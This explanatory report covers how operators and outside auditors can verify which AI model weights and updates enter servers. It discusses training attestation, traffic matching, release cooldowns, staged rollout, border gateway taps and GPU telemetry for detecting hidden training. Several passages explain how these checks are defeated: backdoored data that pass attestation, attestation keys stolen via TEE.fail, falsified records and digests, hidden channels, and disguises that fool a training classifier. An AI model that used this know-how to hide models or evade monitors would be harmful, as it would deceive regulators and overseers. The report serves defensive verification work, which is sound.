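A record of this kind could link a quantised copy to its original without anyone having to repeat the quantisation exactly, and could show that a model was trained on unapproved data. But if the approved data contain a backdoor, the Atlas record will be accurate and will show only that the model was trained on approved data.

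Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests, in which they fine-tuned two fairly small models. Verification time grows in proportion to model size. The organisational burden may be greater, since every company that handles the model has to run compatible software and keep the records.

### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment can also provide evidence about the model that is running now. Cloud companies call this use of isolated memory confidential computing. If the bank ran its model server this way, a check could work as follows:

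1. As the environment starts, the processor computes digests of the software it loads.
2. The model server loads the weights, computes their digest and adds it to the evidence.
3. The bank's verifier sends a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old answer.
4. The server returns a report with the digests and the random number, signed with a key that the chip protects.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the digests with the expected values.

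Step 2 is easy to overlook. The processor's measurements normally cover the software that starts the environment, not the weights that the software loads later, so a report without a digest of the weights could be genuine while the server runs the wrong model. The verifier also has to know that the software in step 1 computes this digest correctly. Even a correct report describes the weights only as they were when the server computed the digest. An attacker might use a security flaw in the server to change the weights in memory afterwards.

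KServe has merged a feature that decrypts models inside a trusted execution environment. This controls who can read a model, but as Kliukovkin points out, it doesn't verify that the model is the one the operator approved.

Spoczynski and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of protected Intel environment slowed the fine-tuning of Llama 2 by less than 10%. Large models also need GPUs, which must be part of the protected environment. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support this, but in 2025 Spoczynski and colleagues still described GPU attestation as difficult to integrate.

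Attestation also depends on the chip keeping its key secret. Atlas does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used inexpensive equipment on a server's memory connection to extract attestation keys. An attacker with a stolen key can sign a false report. The bank can limit this risk on its own servers by controlling who enters the building. A regulator who relies on reports from the bank's hardware has less protection, because the bank controls physical access to the machines.

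## How can observed traffic be matched to approved updates?

An operator can detect unauthorised updates by checking whether an approved release accounts for each transfer. This requires a full list of what the operator has approved and good records of what its machines received, but no examples of past attacks. The list is needed because signatures and digests can show that a file is authentic, but not that the operator decided to install it. The check can't reveal a malicious update that the operator approved by mistake, and traffic alone rarely shows whether an update is harmful.

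### One repository and a record for every release

Suppose the bank sends every update through one internal repository. A separate machine downloads new releases from outside, checks their signatures and puts them in a holding area. Once the bank approves a release, the repository offers it to the model servers. The firewall stops those servers from fetching files from anywhere else.

Each release has a record, for example:

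| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Release | customer-service model, version 8 |
| Digest | digest of the list of file digests |
| Size | 140 GB in 30 files |
| Source | models.example.com |
| Approvers | two named people |
| Time window for installation | Tuesday, 06:00 to 22:00 |
| Valid until | the bank replaces or withdraws it |
| Target machines | 24 named model servers |

The record of an approved update needs both a time window and an end date, because a server may download the same weights again weeks later when a service restarts. With only the window, each of these later downloads would look like an unauthorised update.

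An attacker who could edit the records could make any update look approved, so the bank has to protect them. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme the bank could adapt, designed for the requests that language models send to outside tools. The software first writes each request in a fixed format, so the same content always gives the same digest. It then checks the request against a policy and a time limit, signs it, verifies the signature and adds the request to an append-only log. A request that fails a check does not run. In tests with up to 50,000 requests, the software rejected more than 98.7% of the invalid ones, and verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. The bank would have only a few releases a day, so speed would not matter. However, the scheme assumes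 that no insider is involved and that nobody has stolen the signing key.

### The matching procedure

A program could check one day's updates as follows:

1. **List the transfers.** Take every transfer of more than 1 MB to a model server from the flow records. Combine parallel connections that belong to one download.
2. **Identify the files.** Find the entry in the repository's log for the same machine, time and approximate size. TLS hides the file from a network sensor, but the repository's own log can include its name and digest.
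3. **Find the release.** Look up the digest in the release records. Check that the machine is a target and that the time is within the window.
4. **Explain repeats.** If the server has downloaded this release before, look for a service that started on it at that time.
5. **Check what is running.** Compare the digests that each server reports for its weights, software and system prompt with those in the records.
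6. **Look for missing deliveries.** For each release, check that every target machine received it.
7. **Compare destinations.** List any address or domain that a server contacted for the first time after the update.

If the sensor samples packets, the program must allow for some error in the sizes, especially for adapters. The machines' clocks must also agree, and the program needs a record of which service was using which address at the time, because Kubernetes reuses addresses.

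The flow records and the repository's log can also be used to check each other. If a large transfer has no entry in the log, the file came from somewhere else or somebody deleted the entry. If a logged transfer has no flow record, the sensor probably missed it.

The procedure can produce four kinds of mismatch:

- **A transfer without an approval.** Someone may have skipped the approval process, or an attacker may have delivered a file. If the digest belongs to an approved release, only the machine or the time is wrong.
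- **An approval without a transfer.** The machine may already have had the file, which is common with container images. The digest it reports will usually settle this. If it is still running the old version, the update failed or somebody blocked it.
- **A running digest that differs from the approved one.** The service may not have restarted since the download, in which case the digest will match the previous release. A digest that matches no release is more worrying.
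- **A new outbound connection after an update.** New software often has new features that use the network. But in the attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx, a connection like this was the first useful signal.

### A day's log

Suppose that on Tuesday the bank approves three releases: new weights for 24 model servers, a 100 MB adapter for the same 24 servers, and new serving software for 40 machines. It expects 88 deliveries, but the flow records contain 204 transfers of more than 1 MB. The numbers are made up, but the proportions are plausible for a bank that restarts its services often.

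| Explanation | Transfers explained | Transfers left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 204 |
| First delivery of one of the three releases to a target machine | 87 | 117 |
| Repeat download of an approved release when a service started | 108 | 9 |
| Parts of two interrupted downloads that add up to the right size | 6 | 3 |

A program can do all this without help. It leaves three transfers unexplained, and the other checks add three more cases: a missing delivery, an unexpected digest and a new destination. A person has to look at these six:

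| Case | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Server 7 fetched a 35 GB file that is in no release record | an engineer uploaded a quantised copy for a test | an intruder uploaded an altered model |
| Server 12 received 100 MB from an engineer's laptop | the engineer copied some test data | somebody installed an adapter by hand |
| Server 31, not a target, fetched the new weights | it replaced a broken server and nobody updated the list | somebody is stealing the weights |
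| Server 19 never fetched the adapter | it was off for repairs | somebody is blocking its updates |
| Server 3 reports a digest that matches no release | its software converted the weights while loading them | somebody replaced a file after the download |
| All 40 machines with the new software look up an unfamiliar domain | the new version reports usage statistics | the software contains a backdoor |

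The bank should deal with the unfamiliar domain first, since it affects 40 machines and data may already be leaving. It can block the domain while someone reads the release notes and asks the publisher. For server 3, an analyst can copy the files to another machine and compute their digest there. If that digest is correct, the files are intact and conversion becomes the more likely explanation. For server 12, a log of file writes would show whether the data ended up in the adapter folder.

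The method depends on engineers consistently using the approved process for updates. If engineers at the bank routinely copied files to servers by hand, there would be dozens of unexplained transfers a day, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

### When a pipeline produces the update

Some operators automatically retrain a model on new data and deploy the result. The new weights come from inside the organisation, so they have no outside publisher's signature to check. If the pipeline also writes its own release record, a poisoned update will match that record.

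Zhang and colleagues recommend logging who submitted each update, whether the weights have a valid signature and whether the training job's settings followed an approved policy. They also recommend checking that every model a server fetches came from a known, successful build on a trusted machine. That check would detect a model that an attacker uploaded directly, but not one trained on poisoned data, because the pipeline would still run normally.

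For poisoned data, Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how far the weights have moved. One measure is the L2 norm of the change,

√ Σ (new weight − old weight)²,

summed over all the weights. An unusually large value may be a sign of tampering, but a small value is not reassuring. If ordinary retraining moves each of 70 billion weights by 0.0001, the norm is about 26. An attacker who moves a million weights by 0.01 each gets a norm of only 10. Measuring each layer separately would make such a concentrated change easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues also mention localised shifts as a warning sign, but they give no measurements of how well any of these checks work.

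A simpler safeguard is to let the pipeline submit updates but not approve them. Someone else must then examine the new training data and test the model before the bank creates a release record.

### Waiting before installation

The bank could also keep every new release in the holding area for a few days, so that others have time to discover whether it is malicious. This practice, often called a cooldown, has become common for software packages. In July 2026, GitHub announced that Dependabot, which proposes package updates to developers, now waits three days by default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

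The best evidence for waiting before installing an update is how quickly people have discovered past attacks. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* lists 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and estimates that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, reduced the harm from two and made no difference to eight. Based on the times in the list, a 12-hour wait would have blocked at least five and a three-day wait at least eight. The author chose well-known incidents and says that this was not a controlled study. The eight that a seven-day wait would not have affected include SolarWinds and XZ Utils, which took months or years to discover, and Log4Shell, which was an accidental flaw, not an attack.

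Including Trivy in the count of 11 is probably too generous. *Dependency cooldowns* treats that case as different because the attackers moved existing version labels to malicious code. A tool that checked only the version's age could have mistaken the new code for an old release. The bank can avoid this by starting the wait when its repository first receives a file with a particular digest.

Recommendations for the length of the wait differ:

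- Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) calculates that 12 hours would have stopped two major attacks on npm packages, but it recommends a week.
- Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, recommends eight days, based on how long it took to detect malware in GitHub's database of security advisories.
- The security company JFrog earlier recommended 14 days, according to Dark Reading's *A 2-Week Prescription for Eliminating Supply Chain Threats*.

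*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects before the three-day default began. Only 135 had set a wait, and 64% of their general settings were for seven days. The researchers stress that their study does not show either three or seven days to be the best choice.

Critics object that waiting to install new releases works only because other people don't wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that those who install a release immediately become unpaid testers for everyone else. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) adds that past discovery times were recorded when few people waited, so they can't show how long discovery would take if everybody did. A reply in *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, an online discussion started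 by quad, argues that security companies scan new packages anyway because finding malware is good marketing.

A user discovered the first malicious LiteLLM release by accident, but researchers apparently found the Tensorlake malware by scanning. PyPI says reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx. So if everyone waited to install new releases, some discoveries would probably be delayed, but many would still happen within a few days. Patient attackers are harder to deal with. Datadog expects some to delay their malware until after the usual wait, much as the SolarWinds attackers did.

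### The cost of delaying security fixes

Delaying updates also leaves known flaws open for longer. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from the wait, and GitHub says that critical fixes are "never delayed", but this is true only of fixes that Dependabot recognises as security updates. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) explains that Dependabot proposes a security update only after somebody publishes an advisory about the flaw. If the publisher releases a fix a week before the advisory, the fix counts as an ordinary update until then and has to wait.

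The same study measured how long projects took to adopt security releases from Maven, the main repository for Java packages. The median was 10.4 days for projects that had set up ordinary Dependabot updates, and 73.2 days for those with evidence only of security updates. A deliberate three-day wait would add 29% to the shorter delay and 4% to the longer one, so for many projects slow habits delay updates much more than the wait would. Dependabot may not be the cause of the difference between the groups, since developers who configure it carefully may also be quicker in general.

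Three days can still be too long for a flaw that attackers are already using. Dikbiyik (2026), in *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report*, cites the security company Mandiant's finding that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before public disclosure. Most flaws are less urgent. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that a vulnerable npm package had typically been available for almost six years before anyone published an advisory. But the danger rises once attackers can use the advisory to find the flaw, so those years don't justify a delay afterwards.

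A reasonable rule is to wait by default and make exceptions for fixes to flaws in software the bank runs. PyPI similarly recommends that developers combine waiting with a scanner that finds known flaws. Some projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied permanently exempt particular packages, such as cryptographic libraries.

Delaying an update does less harm for model weights than for software packages, because new weights are seldom urgent. The delay probably also helps less, because automatic scanners can recognise password-stealing code in a package but have no comparable way to find a backdoor among billions of numbers.

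### Tests, staged rollout and rollback

The bank can use the waiting time to test the release. It can ask the old and new models the same questions, using the quantised version if that is what will run, and have people compare the answers. It can also start new serving software in a closed environment and log every connection it attempts. The testers need the authority to stop a release. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025 despite the doubts of expert testers.

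In a staged rollout, the bank installs the release on one server, then on a few more, and finally on the rest. If a fault appears in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing within 30,000 conversations, but somebody still has to notice it. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase may never appear during the rollout. *The demon of the gaps* argues more generally that measures such as staged deployment and automatic rollback improve the odds but can't prevent every failure.

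Staging also makes matching more precise. If the release record lists only one target for the first day, a transfer to any other server that day is a mismatch. The servers still running the old version provide a comparison, so if only the updated server contacts a new domain, the update is the likely cause.

The bank needs to be able to return to the previous release quickly if a new one is faulty. It should keep the previous release in the repository, or preferably on the servers, along with the software and system prompt that worked with it. The rollback also needs its own release record. Otherwise, the matching program will report every server that goes back to the old version, and staff may dismiss a real rollback attack as routine. After rolling back a malicious release, the bank must still replace any passwords that the release could have read, because they may have been stolen.

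### Who may approve an emergency change

An urgent fix may have to skip the wait and most of the staged rollout. The bank should decide in advance who can allow this, because an attacker can create false urgency, for example by announcing a serious flaw and offering a malicious "fix".

One workable rule lets a single on-duty engineer return to a release that the bank has already approved and that has no known security flaw. Anything new would need two people from different teams, such as operations and security. Both should confirm the flaw through a source other than the message that reported it, and approve the change with physical security keys, which a pipeline can't store. After LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule for speed, stolen tokens were enough to approve a malicious release.

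The emergency process should cover system prompts too, since editing a prompt is often the quickest way to limit harm from a misbehaving model. It should still require the signature check, the digest and the release record. The bank could make emergency records expire after 24 hours, so someone has to review the change properly or reverse it.

### What defeats matching

Matching fails if the approval record is false. A dishonest approver, or an attacker who can create valid records, can make any transfer look authorised. An append-only log preserves the evidence, and sending each approver a daily list of the releases approved in their name may expose a stolen account. Neither helps if honest approvers miss a backdoor, because the record is then genuine and the update will pass every later check against it.

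Some changes are too small to stand out in the traffic records. A new 10 kB system prompt is well below the 1 MB threshold in the bank's procedure, and lowering the threshold would flag thousands of ordinary connections. The bank can give each prompt and settings file its own release record and have the servers report the files' digests. This would reveal an unauthorised edit however it reached the server.

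Other changes, such as switching to a model already on the server's disk, involve no transfer that a network sensor could record. During reinforcement learning, new weights may arrive every few minutes, too often for people to approve each version. The bank can instead approve the training job and the machines involved, then create a release record for the final weights before customers use them.

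The digests that servers report can reveal some of these changes, but not if an intruder has full control of the server.

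## Can traffic records prove to an outsider what entered a data centre?

The checks described so far protect an operator from attackers, and nearly all rely on records the operator controls. A regulator or a foreign government may distrust the operator. If the bank wanted to hide a model from its regulator, it could delete flow records, write a false release record and make its servers report the expected digests. States face the same problem with each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that the political feasibility of international agreements on AI can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance.

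In 2026 Naci Cankaya and several co-authors proposed a way for an outside auditor to hold a reliable record of a data centre's traffic without reading it. They assume that the operator may try to hide what its machines do, and that the auditor may try to steal model weights or customers' data.

### Digests at the border

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a Secure Gateway Device, a network tap that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. If the bank downloaded the laboratory's 140 GB model through such a gateway, the process would go like this:

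1. The gateway overwrites parts of the packet headers that could carry hidden messages, and sends the packets on at a fixed rate.
2. It computes one digest for each group of packets. The digest covers the data in the packets but not the headers.
3. It sends the digests, and nothing else, to the auditor over a separate fibre. The bank receives a copy, and both sides note the time.
4. The bank stores the data exactly as they passed the gateway, for as long as the agreement requires.
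5. Later, the auditor picks some of the digests. The bank must then supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the auditor.

The download takes about 97 million packets. If each digest covers 150 packets, as in an example in the paper, the auditor receives about 640,000 digests, which take up 21 MB.

The operator has to store much more than the auditor. Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit on storage for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that sends every token in its own packet and computes a digest for each packet. The auditor would store 200 petabytes a year and the operator 1,260 petabytes, which would need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. The researchers put this at less than 1% of the data centre's cost. If each digest covered 150 packets, the auditor would store about 1.3 petabytes a year.

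Larger groups also protect the operator's secrets. If a digest covered only one token, the auditor could identify the token by computing the digest of each of the roughly 200,000 possibilities and finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each digest over about 100 packets.

### How each side checks the other's equipment

Each side has reason to distrust a gateway processor supplied by the other. A processor from the auditor could leak secrets, and one from the bank could compute false digests. A chip that both sides trust would solve this, but in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers such trust nearly impossible between rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding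 any circuitry, which is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control experts have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The proposed gateway uses passive optical splitters instead. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so part of the light crosses from one to the other. A splitter contains no electronics, and inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope.

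Suppose the auditor supplies the processor that computes the digests. A splitter on its outgoing fibre gives the bank a copy of whatever the processor sends. The bank computes the same digests from its own data, so it will notice if the processor sends anything else. The processor might still signal to the auditor through tiny variations in timing, so a device belonging to the bank receives the digests and sends them on at regular intervals. The auditor has no reason to trust that device, so a second splitter after it lets the auditor's processor confirm that the device did not change the digests.

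The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the headers, and neither side may choose them alone. Each side first commits to a number, for example by sending a digest of it, and then both reveal their numbers. The gateway compares the two bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

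### Later challenges

The auditor can issue a challenge months after the traffic passed. In Cankaya's draft, the secure facility stands inside the operator's own data centre, so confidential data never leave the building. It contains at least three small clusters of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the auditor trusts and one from a third party. All of them receive the same data and carry out the same checks:

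- They compute the digests of the data and compare them with the auditor's.
- They reassemble the packets into files and messages, and compare these with the operator's manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
- If the data include a model's answer, they run the declared model again on the same input and compare the answers.

The facility releases a result only if the clusters agree. If the operator can't supply data that match a digest, it fails the challenge outright. If a repeated run gives a different answer, somebody has to investigate, because the cause may be a wrongly declared model or a technical fault.

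Auditors can check a small random sample of the records. The arithmetic is the same as in a staged rollout. If 0.1% of the records break the rules, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however large the data centre is.

### Bandwidth and cost

Taps at the border are cheap because relatively little data crosses it. Cankaya's research blog, nacicankaya, derives its estimate of 0.77 Gb/s for a unit of 256 GPUs from speeds that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published. Of the unit's 32 servers, six process incoming prompts and 26 generate answers, at about 14,800 tokens a second each:

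- tokens: 26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 a second
- data: 385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB a second ≈ 0.77 Gb/s

Most of the 250 bytes is overhead, because the service wraps each token in a message with an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name. Incoming prompts have far less overhead and total only about 1.8 MB a second. An ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could handle both directions.

This is the minimum traffic for a unit that does nothing but answer questions at full speed. The blog has no data on what else crosses the border of a real AI data centre, so its cost estimate for 200,000 GPUs allows for a hundred times as much traffic, or 60 Tb/s. At that rate, the taps would need about 150 reprogrammable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a 200,000-GPU data centre, cost about $9.3 billion.

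| Position of the taps | What they record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre's |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | digests of everything that enters or leaves | less than 0.01% |
| Links to storage | digests of the weights and data that servers load or save | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between accelerators | random samples of the numbers that GPUs exchange | 0.2–1.5% |

These are the blog's own estimates, and nobody has measured the costs in a working system. The estimates cover only materials, so guards, cameras and inspections would cost extra.

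The storage estimate is inconsistent, because an appendix to the same post gives 0.6–0.75%, which is higher than the range in the table. The parts the appendix lists cost $35,000 to $60,000 for a unit worth $12 million, which fits the table. Some data centres would also need new transceivers, at about $40,000 per unit, bringing the total to 0.6–0.8%. The estimate also assumes that storage links are mostly idle, but they are busiest when weights are being loaded. The operator would therefore have to avoid loading models on too many servers at once, or the taps would fall behind.

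Accelerators exchange too much traffic to record in full. The blog proposes putting a splitter on every link and using a switch to connect one splitter at random to the recording equipment. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic this way would cost about $25,000 per unit.

### What the records show about an update

Suppose the bank downloaded an undeclared model in March, and the regulator asks about it in September. The regulator has had the digests since March, so the bank can't remove them, and it can't construct different data that match them. The bank must either hand over the real data or fail the challenge, which makes the delivery hard to deny.

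The digests don't directly identify the model, because each covers a group of packets, whereas the laboratory publishes digests of whole files. To identify the model, the facility needs all of the model's packets so that it can rebuild the files, compute their digests and compare them with the published ones. The regulator might not need a challenge for a public model that crossed the gateway unencrypted. If the regulator knew where each group of packets began and ended, it could compute the expected digests from its own copy of the model and search its records for them.

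Random checks are much less useful for small updates that arrive only once. A 256-GPU unit that receives 1.8 MB of prompts a second takes in about 155 GB a day. If the auditor samples that day's incoming data in proportion to size, the chance of including an update is:

| Update | Share of the day's incoming data | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 140 GB | 47% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
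| Adapter, 100 MB | 0.06% | 18% | 85% |
| System prompt, 10 kB | 0.000006% | 0.002% | 0.02% |

In a data centre with 800 such units, 3,000 checks would include the adapter only about once in 400 attempts. The auditor can improve the odds by choosing from the manifest, for example by demanding every transfer labelled as a model. But an operator that wants to hide an adapter will label it as something else, and the facility will discover the false label only if the auditor happens to challenge that transfer.

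Border records show which models arrived, but not which of them the servers use. Taps on the storage links help because they record the weights each time a server loads them. According to nacicankaya, these taps can reveal when a server loads an undeclared model, but not extra use of a declared one. If the bank quantised the model after it arrived, the loaded data won't match the delivery, so the bank would have to declare the conversion and let the facility repeat it.

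Recomputing a model's answers could reveal even an update that never crossed the network, such as weights somebody brought in on a portable drive, because the answers will usually differ if the bank declares one model and runs another. This check may miss a backdoored copy until a prompt triggers the backdoor. Cankaya suggests that the auditor could also require digests of the model's intermediate results, which would differ even when the answers don't.

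For this to work, the facility must reproduce the original calculation exactly, including its rounding. It needs the exact weights, GPU type and software versions, and it must know how the operator divided the work among GPUs and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition with a four-billion-parameter model, but the software is not yet efficient.

The digests prove only that an update arrived, not that it is harmless.

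The design also controls incoming traffic less tightly than outgoing traffic. An auditor can ask the operator to show that each outgoing answer came from a recorded input and a declared model. Incoming requests can't be checked this way, because users can write whatever they like. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of hidden messages in requests to later research. If somebody sends a model new instructions inside an ordinary-looking request, the record will include the request, but nothing will mark it as an update.

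### What encryption changes

Cankaya and colleagues would put the gateway just behind the machine that decrypts traffic from outside, so that it records readable data. This works for customers' requests. But when one of the bank's servers downloads a model directly from the laboratory's repository, the TLS connection usually ends at that server, so the gateway records only encrypted data.

The bank can solve this by saving that connection's secret session keys. When the auditor issues a challenge, the bank gives the facility the encrypted data and the keys. The facility checks the encrypted data against the digests, then decrypts the data and rebuilds the file. Handing over old keys puts little at risk because the bank no longer uses them. If the bank has lost the keys, it can prove that it kept the right data but not what the data contain, and the auditor would probably count that as a failure.

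Saving keys is impossible if the hardware keeps them from the operator, as it does in confidential computing. Once the processor has discarded the keys, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them. nacicankaya discusses three alternatives:

- The operator can leave the tapped links unencrypted.
- The auditor's checks can run inside the protected hardware, but then both sides have to trust its manufacturer.
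- An active tap can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which is more complicated and probably slower.

An operator might adopt confidential computing to prove to customers which model it runs, but this would also make its traffic unreadable to an auditor. According to the blog, most of the computing power behind leading AI models still uses unencrypted internal networks, although NVIDIA plans to encrypt more of this traffic.

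### Readings from the accelerators

New weights can also come from training inside the data centre, and so never cross its border. Readings from the GPUs can provide separate evidence of such training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that a monitor can collect every second without slowing the GPU, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. These readings contain no information about the content of the data or the weights. In 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, a random forest distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Training is hard to disguise because it takes about three times as much computation per token as answering questions.

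The researchers also tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise. It had most trouble when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Against disguises of this kind that were not in its training data, it detected 43% to 87% of the AI training. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, about eight GPUs in a 256-GPU unit would appear to be training at any moment, even if all of them were being used to answer questions.

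These results assume that the readings are genuine. The operator controls the software that reports them, so an auditor would need chips with tamper-resistant counters and signed readings. Even genuine readings show only that training took place, not which weights it produced or whether anyone used them.

### Objections and open questions

The proposals depend heavily on physical security. If the bank has a hidden cable, or an employee carries in a drive, the gateway does not record the data that enters that way. Cankaya's draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the taps' cables, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch. The record also starts only when the taps are in place, so it does not cover models that were already inside. The draft describes a way to wipe a machine by filling its memory and disks with random data and then testing that the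 data are there. This takes tens of minutes for memory and hours for disks.

A failed check is hard to interpret because, as Cankaya notes, the cause could be cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. An operator has less to fear from being caught if it expects the auditor to accept excuses, but treating every fault as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. The draft says the two sides need an agreed procedure for investigating failures, but leaves its details open.

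It also leaves open where to put the auditor's equipment and how to install and power it safely. The secure facility particularly worries operators because machines that the auditor trusts handle the operator's secrets there, and even a leak of a few bits could matter.

Hidden channels would also remain. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case these could carry tens of megabits a second in a fully used data centre with 200,000 GPUs, but expect exact repetition of the model's answers to reduce this greatly.

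Some researchers favour the simpler approach of limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines these limits, which could prevent large-scale training while still allowing models to answer questions. They would not record what entered the data centre.

Nobody has built the Secure Gateway Device. Its designers have tested a software simulation at about 39 Mb/s, a twentieth of the traffic from one 256-GPU unit. Similar components work at much higher speeds. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic, and other researchers have built equipment that rewrites packet headers at 100 Gb/s. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

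The engineering company Amodo Design is testing ways to tap the fibres inside data centres. Tapping a fibre with a splitter weakens the signal, and it is not yet clear whether the fastest links can tolerate this. *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates a tap in software, reports that Amodo has listed 17 areas of engineering work for this approach and rated only four as active.
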